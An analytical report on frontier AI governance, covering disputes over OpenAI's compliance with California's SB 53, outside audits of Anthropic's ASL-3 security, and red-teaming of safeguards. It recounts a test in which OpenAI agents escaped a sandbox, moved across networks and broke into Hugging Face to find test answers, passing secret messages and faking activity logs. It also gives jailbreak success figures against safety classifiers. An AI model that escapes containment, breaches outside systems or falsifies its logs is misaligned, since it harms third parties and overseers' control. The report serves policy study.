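OpenAI replied that its framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a complete cyberattack, without human direction. A spokesperson said that the model had not demonstrated this ability in proxy tests, that internal experts agreed, and that the company was "confident" it complied with the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

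Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the criteria did not "look ambiguous" to him. He thought OpenAI was claiming ambiguity to avoid admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is", since a company can adopt whatever plan it likes and change it as needed. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

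### Whether the requirement was ambiguous

The words "in conjunction with" appear in the framework, but not in the requirement. OpenAI set out its cyber rules in a table with separate columns for risks and safeguards. In the risk column, it explained that a model with long-range autonomy might bypass sandboxes and monitoring and so weaken OpenAI's control over every other risk. The safeguards column does not include long-range autonomy as a condition. OpenAI's reading is possible, because the risk explains why the safeguard is there. But Calvin's is more natural, because readers would look for OpenAI's obligations in the safeguards column.

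The readings are closer in practice than they first appear, because even on the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI could have complied by arguing in a Safeguards Report that the model cannot act autonomously. OpenAI lists this in an appendix among the arguments that could show its misalignment safeguards are sufficient. The readings still differ on the burden of proof. The Midas Project's requires OpenAI to show that a High model lacks autonomy before using it widely inside the company, while under OpenAI's, the safeguards requirement begins only once the model has autonomy.

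OpenAI would have struggled to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It wrote in the system card that it had no "robust evaluations and thresholding for long-range autonomy" and relied on substitutes such as the TerminalBench benchmark. Its own cyber results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". US government testers saw the model still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. In one simulated attack, the model set off alarms, found a key in a log file, used it to delete the alerts and then completed the task. The model was following instructions to attack, but a misaligned model would need the same skills.

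Other results favoured OpenAI. The security firm Irregular found that the model solved none of the challenges in a demanding test of multi-stage attacks. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that the model rarely acted covertly. But Apollo also found it better at sabotage than earlier models, and noted that such gains may weaken safety arguments that depend on what a model cannot do.

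The evidence on autonomy was therefore inconclusive, as it was on hacking, but OpenAI treated the two differently. It rated the model High for hacking because it could not rule the capability out, but treated autonomy as absent because the tests had not demonstrated it. This difference is hard to justify because OpenAI itself says the danger comes from the two capabilities combined. The Midas Project's reading of the text is more convincing, although a court might accept that OpenAI's reading was honest.

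### The Hugging Face breach

Five months later, OpenAI's models did much of what the requirement was meant to guard against. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives the sequence of events:

1. OpenAI tested how well its models could hack, with the filters that normally block cyberattacks switched off. It ran them in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only route out was an internal service that fetches software packages.
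2. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to get out.
3. They gained greater privileges and moved between machines on OpenAI's research network until they reached one with internet access.
4. They worked out that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to their test, and broke into its systems, partly with stolen credentials.

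Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions in the intrusion, which it detected and stopped by itself days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. OpenAI said the models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one it had not yet released. The models ran as many separate agents, some of which left secret messages for the others and faked parts of their activity logs. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack.

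OpenAI disclosed its role the week after Hugging Face announced the breach, but SB 53 did not require it to tell the state. The law requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days. That category is mostly limited to incidents that cause serious harm and excludes safety evaluations like this one. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". His statement concerns the duty to report incidents and does not settle whether OpenAI had followed its framework.

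Fortune (2026) reported that experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI's defence from February was now much weaker, because models that escape a sandbox, choose a target and break into it without direction come very close to the company's own definition of long-range autonomy. OpenAI could still argue that it learned of these abilities only from the breach, or that a test is not a "large-scale internal deployment". The breach also does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same abilities in February.

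### Whether the models had reached Critical

Calvin and Johnston also argued that the models met OpenAI's definition of Critical, the level above High. OpenAI did not answer Fortune on this point. The classification matters because the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

A model counts as Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in a very wide range of systems, or if it can carry out a new kind of attack by itself. The table compares both criteria with the published accounts of the breach.

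| Route to Critical | Element of the definition | Evidence from the breach | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown flaws | Develops working exploits without human intervention | The models exploited an unknown flaw in OpenAI's package service | Yes |
| Unknown flaws | "all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" | One such flaw, in an internal service | No |
| New attack | Devises and executes the whole attack | They escaped, crossed the network and entered Hugging Face | Yes |
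| New attack | Uses "novel strategies" | OpenAI gives new unknown flaws as an example of novelty | Probably |
| New attack | Has only a "high level desired goal" | They had a test to pass and chose Hugging Face themselves | Yes |
| New attack | Succeeds against "hardened targets" | OpenAI does not define the term | Unclear |

The breach falls well short of the definition based on unknown flaws. The critics have a reasonable case under the other definition, but it depends on what "hardened" means. The framework does not explain how a hardened target differs from the "reasonably hardened" ones in the definition of High. The framework also describes what a single model can do, but several models took part in the breach.

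OpenAI's framework requires layered defences, divided networks and isolated workloads for High models, and a network that meets those requirements should be fairly hard to cross. OpenAI's easiest answer would be that its research network was not a hardened target, but that would suggest the network fell short of the framework. In its technical report on the breach, OpenAI listed new network protections, tighter confinement of running programs, regular automated security testing and better monitoring among its remedies. These remedies improve the kinds of control the framework already required.

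For this reason the breach is also evidence about security against theft. In May, OpenAI said publicly that it ran its models in sandboxes "with restricted egress by default", meaning limits on outgoing connections. The sandbox was in place but failed, and a human intruder who got into it might have followed the same path. OpenAI had also noticed irregular activity as early as May, according to Mission Local. But an intruder who reached a machine with internet access would still have had to copy the weights, which OpenAI says it protects with encryption and multi-party approval. The breach gives good reason to doubt OpenAI's isolation and monitoring, but it does not show that anyone could have stolen a model.

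### Astra and the duty to halt development

On 7 August, less than two weeks after Fortune published the critics' argument that OpenAI had already reached the Critical level of cyber capability, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that level in Astra, a model it was preparing to release. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) attributed this to expert assessments and to evaluations from the previous few days, so the announcement was not an admission about the models in the July breach. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, making it the first model the company had rated at that level.

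The 2025 framework describes no safeguards for Critical models, though OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any model reached that level. Under a literal reading, the duty to halt ends once OpenAI has "specified" suitable safeguards, but another passage requires it to have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development. OpenAI writes the Critical standard and also decides whether it has met it.

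OpenAI wrote on 1 September that Astra needed stronger safeguards during development and before release. It released the model that month as GPT-6 Astra, with a safety overview comparing it to GPT-5.6 Sol. In that comparison, Astra was much better at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads, and much less likely to make unauthorised transactions, lose data or get around controls. OpenAI was less reassuring about monitoring the model's written reasoning, saying its findings made it important to develop other ways of checking a model's alignment.

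A comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is a weak basis for a safety claim, because that model took part in the July breach. Astra could improve greatly on Sol and still fall short of what a Critical model needs. To judge whether OpenAI followed its framework, an outsider would have to know whether and when it stopped developing Astra, and what standard it wrote before resuming. OpenAI treats a model as High when it cannot rule High out. On the same principle, it should have halted development by 7 August, not on 1 September.

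### The September complaint about missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and named it as the framework that SB 53 requires. It covers four categories of risk and defines tiers from 1 to 3 for how dangerous a model is. In September the Midas Project complained that OpenAI had not assigned a tier in any category to the models it had released since, namely a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra. The group counted at least three violations of the law in 2026, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). At the maximum penalty, three violations would cost OpenAI $3 million.

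OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied. It described the Preparedness Framework, under which it had published evaluations of the models, as "the foundation of our approach". It said the newer document explains how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements". This does not explain the missing tiers. OpenAI chose the newer document as its legal framework, so following the Preparedness Framework is not enough where the two differ.

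But the Midas Project's charge goes further than OpenAI's promise. OpenAI wrote that it estimates risks with the tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and reviews them before accepting a risk. It promised to publish "details of these assessments" when it launches a model, without specifically promising the tiers themselves. It may have assigned them privately. How much the omission matters also varies by category:

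| Category | Tiers in the framework | What outsiders can infer without a published tier |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Tiers 2 and 3 closely match High and Critical | Astra is in tier 3, because OpenAI rated it Critical |
| CBRN | Tiers 2 and 3 use the High and Critical definitions for biology and chemistry | The tier follows from the older rating |
| Harmful manipulation | None; OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" | Nothing |
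| Loss of control | Three, mostly "exploratory" | Nothing reliable |

The complaint is strongest on loss of control, the danger that people will no longer be able to direct or shut down a model. A tier 2 model can reliably evade several kinds of monitoring, including checks of its written reasoning. At tier 3, monitoring can no longer reliably detect whether a model is escaping human control. After July, outsiders had good reason to ask which tier OpenAI thought its models were in, and the Preparedness Framework has no equivalent rating. OpenAI's findings on Astra's behaviour are relevant but do not include the company's overall judgement.

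The September complaint therefore identifies a gap in what OpenAI discloses, and OpenAI may have broken a promise to publish details. The complaint does not show that OpenAI released the models without assessing the risk. The gap matters least for misuse, because readers can already learn from the older ratings most of what the cyber and CBRN tiers would tell them. Even if OpenAI published a tier, readers would not know which protections applied, because OpenAI does not assign particular safeguards to each tier.

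### State investigations and California's lawsuit

State officials have focused on the breach. On 3 August, 15 states demanded an explanation from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Alabama's attorney general announced a subpoena three weeks later (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also served one (Law360, *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*).

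Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. He accuses the company of lacking proper safeguards and of obstructing the state's investigations (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). The state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices and alleges that the company misled the public about how unsafe its products are (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). It wants the court to order changes at the company (Associated Press, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

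No court has ruled on these allegations. They are broader than the Midas Project's complaints because they concern how OpenAI ran its systems as well as what it wrote. The charge of misleading the public resembles SB 53's ban on misleading statements, but older California consumer-protection laws also forbid deception, so the state could win without a ruling on whether OpenAI followed either framework. The case may still produce better evidence than the earlier disputes did, since a court can order a company to hand over internal documents.

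OpenAI has meanwhile asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before, as Fortune (2026) reported in August.

### Misuse findings that the complaints left aside

The February complaint was about misalignment, but the GPT-5.3-Codex system card also contains evidence about misuse, which is closer to the subject of ASL-3. OpenAI's main filter for cyber requests is a "safety reasoner", a model that checks prompts and answers for dangerous content. OpenAI tested it in several ways:

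- Red-teamers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks. They found six that worked on all six test prompts and 14 that worked on only some of them.
- In another 2,151 hours, red-teamers found 132 confirmed cases in which the reasoner should have blocked something and did not.
- On a deliberately difficult set of examples, it caught 77.8 percent of the user prompts and 88.8 percent of the answers that it should have caught. Most of what it flagged was a false alarm.
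- The UK AI Security Institute built a universal jailbreak in about ten hours. With up to 200 tries at each request, it succeeded on 78 percent of them.

OpenAI decided that the jailbreaks its red-teamers had found were "not blocking" and that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. It argued that universal jailbreaks would be hard to find, that it would detect people who used them, and that it could fix any that became public. The British result is evidence against the first argument, at least for skilled attackers. The other two may well hold, because the red-teamers were testing one layer of protection, and a real attacker would also have to avoid account monitoring and bans.

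A critic could reasonably disagree with OpenAI's decision but would find it hard to show that the company broke its framework. OpenAI promised safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and left its Safety Advisory Group to assess them and its leadership to make the final decision. The Midas Project could allege violations because a set of safeguards was missing altogether in February and a set of ratings was missing in September. Disputes over misuse are usually about safeguards that exist but may be too weak, and SB 53 is much harder to use against those.

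The system card's account of security is also vague. Its two short paragraphs list types of control but still name no attackers. They refer to the weights "used to power ChatGPT agent", a product from the previous July, which suggests that OpenAI reused older text. This vagueness already made OpenAI's security claims hard for outsiders to test, and it also leaves the attorney general little to enforce.

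## Reviews by outsiders with confidential access

The companies hold much of the evidence that Greenblatt and Habryka lacked. Anthropic knows when it decided that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3, and it has the Safeguards Report on security and its contracts with cloud companies. Developers let a few outsiders see such material, or attack a model before its release. These reviewers can learn far more than an uninvited critic, but they and the developers have published little of what the reviewers learned.

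### The audits behind ASL-3 security

In the report that accompanied Claude Opus 4, Anthropic described several outside checks on its security. The only audits specific to ASL-3 covered Anthropic's first design for the new controls, and the company wrote that they led to "important suggestions" for improvement. It did not name the auditors, describe the suggestions or say which ones it had adopted.

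An audit of a design can establish that a company plans to require a second person's approval before anyone handles the weights, but not that staff always follow the rule. In May 2025 Anthropic was still working to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. The policy required Anthropic only to "develop plans" for audits, so the company could declare the Security Standard met before an outsider had audited the new controls in operation. Anthropic expected the audits to include independent validation of its threat models, checks on whether a sample of the controls worked, and regular tests by red-teamers with a record of success in competitions. It reported that penetration testers carry out simulated attacks on its systems, but it gave no results.

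Anthropic also held audited certifications or attestations for SOC 2 Type 2, CSA STAR Level 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001. These are general standards for managing information security, cloud services and AI systems. Meeting them is good evidence that a company runs an orderly security programme, but an auditor can grant all four without testing whether a corporate espionage team could copy a model's weights.

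In the same report, Anthropic wrote that companies hosting its models must have security controls equivalent to its own, including "insider threat protections", audit logs, penetration tests and approval before anyone gets access. This is more specific than anything its employees told Habryka. But if the hosts' protections only have to match Anthropic's, they may also not cover sophisticated insiders, the group in dispute. Anthropic did not report that an auditor had checked any host against the list.

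The 2025 policy also included a commitment to a roughly annual outside review of procedure. Greenblatt's question about the weeks before 14 May 2025 is largely procedural, so a reviewer with the relevant dates could have answered it.

### Invited attacks on Claude's safeguards

Anthropic has published more about outside tests of its misuse safeguards, though mostly about versions it did not release. Before the launch, it ran a bug bounty with HackerOne in which participants attacked the new classifiers on an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic chose the test questions and decided who could take part. It then moved the bounty to Claude Opus 4.

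Anthropic reported that these participants and other red-teamers had found "several" ways to extract information of concern. It said that most of the answers were much worse than an unguarded model would have given, "but this has varied", and that it had an effective remedy for each method. It did not publish the number of testers, the hours they spent or how many of the methods were universal. The detailed figures in its safeguards report come from the public challenge and from an earlier study in which 405 invited red-teamers spent more than 3,000 hours.

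The public challenge was easier than a real attack in one respect. An automated grader, which someone building a weapon would not have, scored the participants' answers, so they knew when they were getting closer. The successful participants needed at least 40 rounds of this feedback on the sixth question, and after answering seven of the eight questions, they needed at least three more hours for the last. But Anthropic acknowledged that a real attacker's questions might be easier to jailbreak than its eight, and that attackers would adapt to classifiers, which were then unusual.

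Publishing the missing figures would probably not help attackers much. OpenAI published how many hours its red-teamers spent on GPT-5.3-Codex and how many universal jailbreaks they found.

An invited reviewer can also check whether the safeguards are on everywhere, which someone attacking the public service cannot do. In 2025 Anthropic promised to keep an inventory of where its models were deployed and whether the classifiers could cover each place. It also promised that if it learned of a change that seriously weakened its case, the Responsible Scaling Officer would investigate and act within 30 days. The contractor chats still ran without the blocking classifiers for eleven months. Anthropic may not have counted contractors' work as a deployment under these commitments. A reviewer with a list of every route to the model could have compared it with the list of routes the classifiers covered,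 without having to break any safeguards.

### FAR.AI's test of GPT-5

FAR.AI, which later produced the uninvited leaderboard, worked with OpenAI in 2025 to test GPT-5. According to its newsletter, *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, the safeguards against CBRN misuse were stronger than those on earlier OpenAI models such as o3, but the team still managed to "fully bypass all real-time safeguards". OpenAI mitigated the vulnerability before release. FAR.AI also reported finding critical vulnerabilities in the safeguards of Claude Opus 4 and working with Anthropic to mitigate them, but gave no details.

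The newsletter leaves out how long the bypass took, so readers cannot compare it with the 40 hours a red team needed to bypass Claude's biological safeguards. FAR.AI did not describe the method or the repair, but planned to share more after a disclosure period. It also did not report whether it had attacked the system again after the repair. The finding concerns only the safeguards that act while a user is talking to the model. OpenAI can also detect misuse afterwards and close accounts, so the finding does not show that someone could have used the bypass for weeks without being stopped.

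If FAR.AI had waited until GPT-5 was public, customers would have had access to the vulnerable version until it was repaired. The public also learned that the safeguards had failed, which a developer might have preferred to keep private. But FAR.AI announced the failure and the repair together, and it is unclear whether FAR.AI could have disclosed the failure if OpenAI had released the model without a repair.

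In another project described in the same newsletter, FAR.AI measured how often models tried to persuade simulated users to accept harmful ideas, such as violent radicalisation, and sent the results to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. It then repeated the test on newer versions, which let it check whether the models had improved. In some cases the rate had fallen by more than 50 percentage points. FAR.AI published no such before-and-after figures for the GPT-5 repair.

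### Government testers

The UK AI Security Institute's jailbreak of GPT-5.3-Codex, which concerned cybersecurity, is the clearest public example of a government test of ASL-3-level safeguards. The developers published this result and the British and American findings on Claude Fable 5 in their own documents, so they chose how to present them.

The British institute can also publish its own evaluations. When Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos too dangerous to release, the institute was the only non-American body with access to assess its safety, according to CEPA, a think tank. Within a week, the institute published an evaluation in which it warned that Mythos could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure.

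The Mythos evaluation tested the model's capabilities, not its safeguards. The finding was alarming, but it agreed with Anthropic, which had withheld the model because it was dangerous. The evaluation therefore doesn't show how freely an institute could publish a finding that a company's safeguards were inadequate, which would contradict the company that gave it access.

### Who sets the scope, pays and publishes

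| Reviewer | Who set the scope | Who paid | What became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors of Anthropic's ASL-3 design | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | That they had suggested important improvements |
| Certification auditors | A general standard, applied to the systems a company submits | Normally the company | The certification |
| Participants in Anthropic's bounty | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic's summary |
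| FAR.AI, on GPT-5 | Not disclosed in its newsletter | Not disclosed in its newsletter | FAR.AI's summary |
| UK AI Security Institute, on GPT-5.3-Codex | Not disclosed by OpenAI | The British government, which funds the institute | The result, in OpenAI's system card |
| FAR.AI, on the 2026 leaderboard | FAR.AI | FAR.AI | Its methods and results |
| Greenblatt, Habryka and Stein-Perlman | Themselves | No developer, as far as is known | Their full arguments |

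Invited reviewers had better access than uninvited critics, who often had to guess at the facts, but less freedom to publish their conclusions. Participants in Anthropic's bounty, for instance, need the company's consent to discuss what they find.

The need for access can bias outside testers, just as payment can. FAR.AI names Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the UK AI Security Institute among its funders. None of these sells AI models, but FAR.AI still needs a developer's cooperation to test a model before release. Any tester in that position has some reason to avoid a verdict that might stop the developer from inviting it back.

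A company's control over the scope of an audit may matter more than the auditor's competence or honesty, because the company can hire a competent, honest auditor to check something nobody disputes. Even if Anthropic deserves all four of its certifications, Habryka's question about the cloud companies' executives would remain open.

### Secrecy and what a confidential audit could settle

A company has good reasons not to publish a full account of its security. Revealing where the model weights are stored, who can approve access and which alarms are unreliable would help a thief. Its contracts with cloud companies also contain those companies' secrets. Readers without security training could do little with the raw documents.

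In a confidential audit, a few specialists read the sensitive material and publish only their conclusion. NCC Group's review of Amazon's Nitro System worked roughly like this. Readers who trust NCC Group no longer have to rely on Amazon's word alone.

An auditor could write a useful one-page conclusion about an ASL-3 determination without helping a thief much. The auditor would state which version of the policy they used, which systems, dates and attackers the audit covered, and whether Anthropic met the standard.

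An auditor with access to Anthropic's internal records could settle Greenblatt's question about compliance. Habryka's question would be harder to settle because it depends partly on whether Anthropic's word "insider" includes a host's management, which no inspection of a data centre can determine. The auditor could examine the hardware and contracts to find out whether that management could get at unencrypted weights, then report a result under each reading of "insider". This would show whether the disagreement over the word makes any practical difference.

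If an auditor publishes a negative verdict, thieves learn which company to attack. The auditor could inform the company and the government first, then publish the verdict after a fixed period, even if the company has not repaired the problem. FAR.AI already waits before it publishes details of a jailbreak. Security weaknesses may take longer to repair than a classifier, which would justify a longer delay but not withholding the verdict permanently.

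Confidential audits also have drawbacks. The auditors become another group of people who know how the weights are protected, so they need vetting too. An audit's verdict also goes out of date as the company changes its systems, its staff or the policy itself.

### The House of Commons committee

RAND studied how nuclear, chemical and health care regulators get companies to follow security standards, and drew lessons for AI developers. It found that such a system needs leadership and institutional capacity, security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and enforcement. The recent British, Californian and federal American proposals each include some of these.

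The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. The third is the lack of independent verification of safety claims. Others include the lack of legal powers to obtain access to models, require evidence of safety before release, and restrict or halt a deployment.

The committee praised the AI Security Institute but pointed out that it is not a regulator and depends on voluntary cooperation, which does not guarantee "action when public and company safety assessments differ". A disputed safeguard determination is one such case. The committee wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to make these decisions. It had already raised the issue in September, in *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), which included among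 its possible questions whether companies should decide for themselves if their models need independent testing.

Britain therefore has much of the expertise that RAND's first condition calls for, but no legislation on frontier AI to set requirements or enforce them. A select committee can only recommend, so its report does not yet enable an auditor to settle whether a developer's claims are true. A new law would help with security only if it required more than access to models. A tester with access to a model can attack its misuse safeguards, but needs to examine the company's buildings, staff and cloud contracts to judge whether somebody could steal the weights. Most of those buildings, staff and contracts are probably outside Britain. The committee noted that most of the leading models come from firms headquartered in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction.

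### The Carnegie report on California's law

California's SB 53 requires developers to follow their published frameworks and lets the state sue them if they don't, which is part of what Britain lacks. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, advises California on putting the law into practice. As the report describes it, the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies get powers to verify their claims.

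Verification is less developed. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", meaning the people and organisations able to check developers' claims. SB 53 requires developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but it doesn't require them to give auditors access. As the law stands, an auditor could settle a dispute over security only if the developer agreed or the state obtained the evidence in an investigation.

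The report also says California must decide how detailed companies' frameworks should be. That detail matters for security because an auditor could check Anthropic's controls against the attackers the company has named, but would first have to decide what OpenAI's vaguer wording requires.

Some contributors to the report have since changed jobs. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the writers, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser, is at OpenAI. Another writer, Michael Chen, works for California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' confidential risk summaries. They finished their work on the report before moving, and the report discloses the moves, so the moves give little reason to doubt its advice. They do suggest that developers and governments recruit from the same small group of specialists, which will make independent auditors harder to find.

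### The White House timetable for auditors

The federal government has obtained a promise of outside auditors, though not a legal duty to hire them. In September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed an accord on AI safety, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary and as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The accord contained no deadlines, but the White House announced some on 3 December, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports:

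- **By 31 December 2026**, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls.
- **By 31 January 2027**, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

The auditors will therefore start before the companies have to settle the standards for the controls. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of the dated commitments requires a company to publish its auditor's findings or gives anyone but the company a say in choosing the auditor.

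The audits may not cover theft of model weights. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, the companies agreed on controls that monitor models' alignment and ensure that they "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Unexpected access of this kind was behind the Hugging Face breach. Auditors hired to "monitor model safety" could also examine the security of the weights, but the published wording does not require it.

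By RAND's criteria, the accord provides for some verification but has weak requirements and no enforcement. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding, so that could change. CEPA reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI has called for an American-led forum to set standards, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supports an American standards body. A shared standard would let auditors test a company against criteria it had not written alone.

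A company could still use the timetable to settle a dispute voluntarily. Anthropic, for example, could ask its new auditor whether the ASL-3 Security Standard covers the cloud companies' management, whether Anthropic's protections would stop those managers, and whether the protections met the earlier standard in May 2025. Anthropic would also have to promise in advance to let the auditor publish the answers, including unfavorable ones.
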